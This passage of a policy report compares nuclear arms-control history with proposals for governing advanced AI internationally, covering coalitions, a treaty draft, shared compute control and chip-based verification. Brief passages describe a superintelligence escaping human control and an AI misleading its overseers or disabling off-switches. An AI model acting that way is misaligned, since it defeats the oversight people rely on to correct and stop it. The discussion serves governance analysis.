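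Some evidence also suggests that civilian nuclear power spreads weapons less than people assume. *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017) reports that more than 15 countries sought the bomb after the first power reactor opened, and only five of them already had an energy programme when they began. A country with such a programme has more expertise, but foreign suppliers and inspectors also watch it more closely. This doesn't excuse the sale to India, whose plutonium came from a research reactor with weak safeguards.

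### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments turned these loose arrangements into a bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognized nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons for the time being but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

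The superpowers supported the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) out of self-interest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. When Baruch made his earlier offer, only the United States had these weapons.

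The treaty's record on the spread of nuclear weapons is good. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

Deterrence helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built bombs, but they had American nuclear protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons work. The American guarantee made it safer for Japan to renounce nuclear weapons, and Japan's promise gave its neighbours less reason to want them. The rule against acquiring these weapons was probably more valuable with deterrence than it would have been alone, as Peters's claim of complementarity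 requires. But deterrence also left these allies relying on the weapons that the treaty was supposed to help abolish.

The promise of disarmament has not been kept. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026, but SIPRI expects it to start rising again (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that the number available for military use had already grown by about 130 in a year. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

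In May 2026, the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators weakened the draft by removing the statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. They also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, even though the United States and China had accepted that principle in Lima.

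The final dispute was about Iran. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to reach consensus to language about Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. The dispute has roots in Atoms for Peace, since, according to Wilson Center's *Atomizing Iran*, many people trace Iran's programme to a 1957 agreement with the United States.

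The treaty still has 191 parties. For decades, most of them have tolerated the nuclear powers' failure to disarm as promised, presumably because they value their neighbours' restraint more than they resent the hypocrisy. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that this tolerance will last.

### The Helsinki Final Act

In August 1975 the United States, Canada and 33 European states, including the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, and the Final Act declared them inviolable, though states could still change them peacefully by agreement. In exchange, Western governments won commitments to respect human rights, reunite divided families and let information cross borders more freely. The signatories also promised 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000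 troops.

The Final Act was not a treaty and contained no penalties. Its signatories agreed only to meet again and review how well they had kept their promises.

Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act, and citizens began to quote it. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to record violations, and Czech and Slovak dissidents launched Charter 77 soon afterwards. Soviet authorities sent Orlov to a labour camp and had broken up the Moscow group by 1982.

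Scholars disagree about how much the human-rights commitments achieved. Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that they gave dissidents and foreign supporters a shared standard, which helped end communist rule. Sarah Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011) follows the network of activists and diplomats who kept raising abuses at the review meetings until Mikhail Gorbachev's government began to respond. Stephen Kotkin's *Uncivil Society* (2009) puts much more weight on the failures of the communist establishments. The Final Act made repression more embarrassing for governments that wanted trade and respectability, though it probably did not bring down any government alone.

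Linking the two halves of the bargain was clever because Moscow could not openly repudiate the human-rights commitments without casting doubt on the borders it had spent years trying to secure. Many Americans of Eastern European descent thought the West had conceded too much, because the bargain seemed to approve Soviet control of their families' countries. Western governments replied that they had accepted only what they were not going to change by force anyway.

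Trust grew slowly. In 1986 the same series of meetings produced the Stockholm agreement, which let states inspect one another's military activities on the ground and gave the host no right to refuse.

### Why some of the bargains held

Reciprocal benefits worked best when each side received something early. Countries that joined the NPT could buy reactors within a few years, and the Soviet Union got its statement on borders the day the Helsinki Final Act was signed. The NPT left disarmament until last, and it was never completed. *Superintelligence Strategy* risks the same outcome because it also leaves the sharing of AI's benefits until after deterrence has worked. Poorer countries would be wise to ask for some of those benefits at the start.

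Nuclear inspections succeeded when inspectors had something to count. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so its inspectors check that a civilian plant is not missing that much. They do not monitor the warheads of the five recognized nuclear powers, which largely avoided the conflict between transparency and security by exempting themselves. When the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their missiles in 1972, they relied on satellites to verify compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's.

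Each superpower could let the other count its land-based missiles because it also had hard-to-find submarines, which meant that knowing the missile sites was not enough for a disarming attack. AI data centres have no equivalent of the submarine yet, so the same openness about them would be more dangerous.

Leaders also had to fear the shared danger before they would cooperate. Baruch and Eisenhower warned eloquently of nuclear war, but Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban only in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, Ferguson (2026) wants AI to have the kind of doctrine and arms control that stabilized the Cold War. But governments took almost two decades to begin building those arrangements, and were lucky to avoid nuclear war in the meantime.

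### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it offers concepts such as deterrence, warnings about past mistakes and an easier way to discuss ambitious proposals. She is right, but a politician who borrows the phrase "arms race" may ignore the warnings.

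Governments controlled the early nuclear programmes, so a treaty could bind the main developers directly. Private companies build most advanced AI and make money from it, so an AI treaty would work only if each government imposed it on companies that might lobby against it. Stopping a training run would also disrupt far more commerce than closing a plutonium plant did in 1946.

AI models are also easy to copy. Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be stolen while the original stays intact, and the thief can make as many copies as they like. Inspectors can't confirm that a government has deleted its last copy of a model, whereas they can watch it dismantle a warhead. Hatz discusses a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who doubts that even wartime secrecy would keep rivals far behind. Ord therefore advises against leaving work on AI safety until a powerful system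 is nearly ready.

The thresholds are much less certain for AI, because instruments around the world can detect a nuclear explosion but not the gradual automation of AI research. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little strategic benefit once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being valuable. The superpowers accepted the NPT when neither could escape vulnerability to the other. Two states that each still hope to gain a decisive lead in AI have less reason to reach an agreement.

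Deterrence also assumes that governments control their weapons. A warhead can explode by accident, but it doesn't make plans or resist its owner. If a superintelligence escaped human control, nobody could stop it by threatening the government that built it.

Many researchers see computing hardware as the best substitute for fissile material. It shares some, but not all, of the properties that made nuclear inspection possible.

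| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Needs large, specialized plants. | Depends on a few companies and their factories. |
| Detection | Gives off radiation. | Gives off none, though large data centres use a lot of power. |
| Dangerous amount | Inspectors have fixed figures. | Nobody knows, and better algorithms reduce it. |
| Civilian use | Most power reactors use uranium that is too weak for a bomb. | The same chips can serve a hospital or train a cyberweapon. |
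| After use | Each new bomb needs more. | A trained model can run on other chips. |

A state could therefore count chips to find out who can train the largest models, but would learn much less about what those models can do or where copies have gone. In work that Hatz cites, Mauricio Baker is fairly optimistic that inspectors could manage these problems if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. Nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and governments then gave them wider powers. But if inspectors missed a secret superintelligence project, governments might not get the chance to improve the rules.

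## Which proposals put both into one arrangement?

Several proposals for advanced AI follow the Baruch Plan by combining shared benefits with enforcement in one arrangement. Some would put a group of democracies in charge, while others would have the United States and China run it jointly.

### Bostrom's common good principle

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and in keeping with widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom suggested that individuals and companies could first adopt the principle as a voluntary moral commitment. Governments could later write it into laws and treaties, once its vague wording had been turned into verifiable requirements.

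One such requirement might be a windfall clause, a company's promise to share any profits above an extremely high level with everyone. Signing costs the company almost nothing, because it will probably never earn that much. If it did, it would be richer than most governments, and its owners would have a strong incentive to look for a loophole.

A leading state is even harder to bind. The principle includes no judge of whether the leader is serving humanity, and an American or Chinese president could honestly believe that their own country's control of superintelligence would benefit the whole world. To restrain either of them, the principle would need the parts of a security strategy that let other countries see what the leader is building and stop it.

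### Coalitions of democracies

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share AI's benefits with more and more countries if they supported its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that the remaining adversaries would eventually prefer this bargain to further competition.

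The entente offers benefits to others and threatens rivals, but the same few governments control both the benefits and the threats. The 2024 essay did not propose outside inspection of the coalition's laboratories or a limit on what its members could build.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still considers denying chips to China perhaps the most important single measure, but he adds some limits on how democracies use AI. He wants them to use it for defence only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He is less strict about autonomous weapons, which can help defend a democracy, but he fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He hopes these limits will grow into an international taboo, and he would count some of the worst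 abuses as crimes against humanity.

Amodei was generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI at that point, but he made an exception for biological weapons because even dictatorships don't want a massive bioterrorist attack. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he asked for stricter rules at home, with mandatory testing of frontier models and a power to block or reverse the release of those that fail. In September he was among the company heads who called for international cooperation at the UN.

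In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a coalition whose members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI on their own territory to prevent catastrophes. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and dangerous model weights away from states that don't join.

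O'Keefe provides the kind of mechanism that Peters's claim of complementarity lacks. The shared benefits compensate members for following the safety rules and export controls, and the controls stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. In 2024 the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so exclusion would have harmed outsiders.

Benefits could include subsidized use of AI models, help adapting them, reserved computing power, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipient countries to shape the offer from the start, but he warns that a state could collect chips and model weights and then leave the coalition. The coalition could avoid this by running the models on its own computers and giving countries access that it can cut off at any time. A poor country might reasonably find such access less attractive after Anthropic suspended two models in June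 2026.

An international organization would set the safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organization's experts would inspect, members would assess one another, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to hardware. O'Keefe acknowledges that this works best when private companies build most frontier AI. Governments may enforce the standards less strictly on their own military projects, which would bring back the problem of national-security exemptions.

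### A treaty between rivals

A coalition without China can't stop a Chinese project that uses Chinese chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore propose starting with the United States and China and trying to bring in everyone else. They estimate that an American pause would give the world only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years.

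Abecassis had criticized MAIM for lacking a clear line, and the draft sets one based on the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Members would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations (a trillion trillion). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would not. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. The draft would also ban research that makes AI more capable or makes cheating easier to hide.

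Scher and colleagues expect these restrictions to last until researchers have a long record of solving AI alignment problems, which could take decades. In return, members could own and make AI chips under supervision, run today's models, and get exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Members would generally not supply AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. The draft doesn't oblige rich members to share their wealth from AI, so it offers poorer countries much less than *Chips for Peace* does.

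An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and each would have a veto. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would allow "protective actions" against a project, from cyberattacks to military strikes. A state that acted would have to explain its target publicly, say what would end the attack, keep harm to civilians low where practical, and take no territory. This resembles MAIM but adds a written rule, inspectors and a review afterwards.

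The draft would also move most AI chips into declared facilities, partly so that other states could watch and disable them more easily. Its designers think that making the inspected sites easier to attack helps deterrence, though it still gives governments a reason to hide a site.

### Sharing control of the computers

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a more recent proposal, extends MAIM towards joint control. An international organization would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites and develop advanced AI there, and states could not develop frontier AI anywhere else. The organization would share the resulting technology among its members and allocate computing power partly by population and need.

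The AI organization would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries under a common authority after the Second World War. It could punish a member by cutting off its access to models or chips. Members would also hold remote off-switches for the computers, and roughly 30% of members acting together could use them. As a last resort, a single state could bomb a computing site, so the sites would be far from cities.

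This proposal comes closest to full integration, because the same computers provide the shared benefits and serve as hostages for good behaviour. The United States would also have to give up far more than under the other plans. France, Britain and the EU would first form a coalition of willing states, then press the others to join by announcing in advance how they might escalate against a dangerous project. France has its own nuclear weapons and so depends less on American protection than Finland does, but its threats could still endanger NATO. The proposal's author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

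### What the developers asked for

American AI companies began to call for something similar in 2026, though in much less detail. In May, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported a US-led international body that would include China. OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist published the company's plan on 8 June (Altman and Pachocki, *Built for broad benefit*, 2026). They want an international organization to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (quoted in Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

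A few days earlier, Anthropic had made its own call for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as quoted in Scientific American. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. It warns that people might lose control of AI systems that can build their own successors. Anthropic did not offer to stop alone. An account from Fudan University explains that one company's pause would achieve little, so laboratories in several countries would have to pause together, with effective verification.

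In July, employees of several rival companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Peter Wildeford told the magazine that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

These offers require little of the companies until somebody meets the conditions. They leave open who would order a slowdown, what would trigger it and how anyone would punish a violation. Anthropic's position is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish to deny chips to China, since a verified pause requires Chinese laboratories to take part. Amodei could answer that chip controls give China a reason to negotiate. Still, after these calls, governments can no longer excuse inaction by saying that the whole industry opposes limits.

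The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes the premise that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the objection is right, a slowdown would delay useful technology for very little gain in safety.

### How could anyone check?

The draft by Scher and colleagues describes verification in the most detail. Each member would first have 120 days to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would come near the limit. Members would update their declarations every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

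Other states would compare the lists with sales records, satellite images and electricity use. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether a site with 1,000 could be found, and think finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A government that wanted to cheat could therefore spread its chips over many small sites, though the chips would then be harder to use together.

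Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. But tracking new chips would not cover those already sold, and China is building its own supply chain.

At declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. They could install cameras, measure power use, and repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between the chips, since training needs much faster connections than ordinary use. For a run that needs approval, the operator would hand over the code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to agree in writing before the run began.

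This could miss some training, because developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results, and most of that work looks like ordinary use. The draft would also give foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter for national security, the sites a rival worries about most. Security features built into chips could help, but Scher and colleagues think good ones need another two to five years of development.

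The draft allows surprise inspections of undeclared sites. A country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and would face at most 20 such visits a year. The main weakness is that the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better rule. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to rely heavily on their own spies, and propose offering asylum to whistleblowers.

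Lastly, inspectors would watch the researchers. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough that officials could interview many of them and notice if a group disappeared into a secret project. This will work less well as AI takes over more of the research, because a laboratory can then do a great deal with very few people.

Better methods also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years for a run of 10²⁴ operations. After two years of progress at that rate, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in 81 days. Some estimates that include improvements made after the main training run put the gain nearer tenfold a year, which would cut the time to about a week. The ban on research is meant to stop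 this progress, and it is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce.

### A suspected secret training run

Suppose satellites show new power lines and cooling equipment at an old aluminium smelter in a country that has joined none of these arrangements. Customs records suggest that front companies bought about 10,000 H100s. The government says the building is a weather-forecasting centre.

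| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's principle | Nobody in particular | No standard | Criticism |
| Entente | Coalition governments, probably led by the United States | Their own intelligence | Deny more chips, rely on military superiority, offer benefits for changing course |
| *Chips for Peace* | Members, under agreed procedures | Intelligence and trade records, with no right to inspect an outsider | Tighter controls on chips, cloud computing and model weights, or an invitation to join |
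| OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Draft agreement | Any member can act, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards | "Credible evidence" of a project that breaks the limits | Normally sanctions first, then sabotage, seizure or a strike |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | The organization, a large minority of members, or one state | Missing chips and members' intelligence | Cut off access, use any off-switches, then escalate as far as missiles |

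Time is short under all of these proposals. With 10,000 H100s, the project could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. A run a hundred times larger would take around four months, which leaves time for diplomacy if somebody notices the site early. Export controls would come too late in this case because the chips have already arrived.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks. Imagine that only 2% of unexplained data centres hide a dangerous project. Suppose that signs like these appear at 90% of the dangerous sites and 10% of the harmless ones. The chance that this site is dangerous is then

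(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

A state that bombed every such site would be wrong about five times out of six.

Inspection would help a great deal, but an outsider has no duty to allow it, and even an innocent government may have trade or military secrets to protect. Suppose that guilty governments refuse 90% of the time and innocent ones 50% of the time. A refusal then raises the probability of a dangerous project only to 25%. If the members offer computing power and medical AI in return for a visit, and the refusal rate among innocent governments falls to 20%, a refusal raises the probability to 45%.

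The numbers are this report's own, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Sharing benefits makes the security side of the arrangement work better because it gives innocent states a reason to accept inspections. A refusal is then more suspicious, which helps the members avoid attacking the wrong country, although a 45% probability is still a poor basis for a missile strike.

The draft agreement is weakest on protective actions. Its members promise not to treat a justified protective action as provocation, but the country under attack has made no such promise and may have nuclear weapons. The draft calls these actions a last resort, yet it lets members skip the earlier steps when time is short, as it nearly always would be. If the United States carried out such a strike, the Executive Council apparently could not condemn it without American consent.

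The Multi-Sovereign strategy makes it easier to shut a project down. In an organization with 40 members, 12 could trigger the off-switches, so a great power would struggle to protect a friendly country's project. But 12 states could also shut down a harmless project over bad intelligence or a trade dispute. Its designer suggests that the threshold could be higher, perhaps above half, which would reduce false alarms but also make it easier to shield a guilty state. Whatever the threshold, smuggled chips might not have a working off-switch.

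### Is a coalition just dominance in moral language?

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy harms American security, whatever one's ethical views. He reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". His objection is strong if nobody can yet control superintelligence, because winning the race would then endanger the coalition too.

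Amodei replies that somebody will have the most powerful AI, and that an autocracy could use it to make repression permanent at home and impose it abroad. He also admits that democracies could use it against their own citizens, and lists AI companies, including his own, among the dangers. His argument supports keeping China from dominating more than it supports letting a coalition dominate.

Two fair tests are whether a rival could join without changing its form of government and whether the founders would accept the rules they impose on others. The entente does badly on both. *Chips for Peace* does better because it mainly requires members to act safely and its rules also bind the founders, though O'Keefe leaves open whether it should admit countries that aren't democracies. A Chinese official would have good reason to distrust the proposal until O'Keefe settled that question.

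### Would a treaty come too late?

The draft agreement assumes that nobody has yet trained an AI that can do much of AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that once such a system exists, limits on training will not be enough, and governments will also have to control how people use existing models. The eightfold rise in code at Anthropic suggests that such a system may be close. In 2025, Scher and colleagues considered their plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but none did.

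They would start with measures that build confidence and openness, and add stricter ones as political support grows. This is sensible, but each year of delay brings more chips to find and more capable models to control. The Multi-Sovereign strategy cites the European Coal and Steel Community, whose institutions were at work little more than two years after France proposed it. But France and West Germany, unlike the United States and China today, were no longer rivals for supremacy and had an outside power, the United States, encouraging them.

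A late agreement could still be worth having. After a frightening accident, governments that had already counted their AI chips and trained inspectors could reach one much faster than governments that had made no such preparations.

### Would shared control concentrate power?

Any body that can stop every dangerous AI project in the world could abuse that power. The Multi-Sovereign strategy would let its organization use advanced AI only for limited purposes, give a parliament the right to dismiss its leaders, and leave the off-switches with the states. These checks would help against a corrupt director, but they would help less if the organization's AI became so capable that its staff could use it to mislead the members or disable the switches.

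The draft agreement avoids this danger by prohibiting superintelligence. It would still require officials to track chips and monitor researchers, which a repressive government might use as cover for watching its critics. Scher and colleagues respond that a race is worse, because one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. That is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who expects AI to develop more gradually would see governments gaining real new powers in exchange for protection from an unlikely event.

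The draft also gives most countries little say. Brazil or Nigeria could recommend an amendment, but the Executive Council could ignore it, and could change the treaty without their consent. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting who has power over AI, and a small council can act faster. The council could admit more members, but under the consensus rule each new one would gain a veto over inspections. If decisions required a large majority instead, the council could give other countries real influence without letting any one of them stop an inspection. The United States and China would then have to accept that they could be outvoted.
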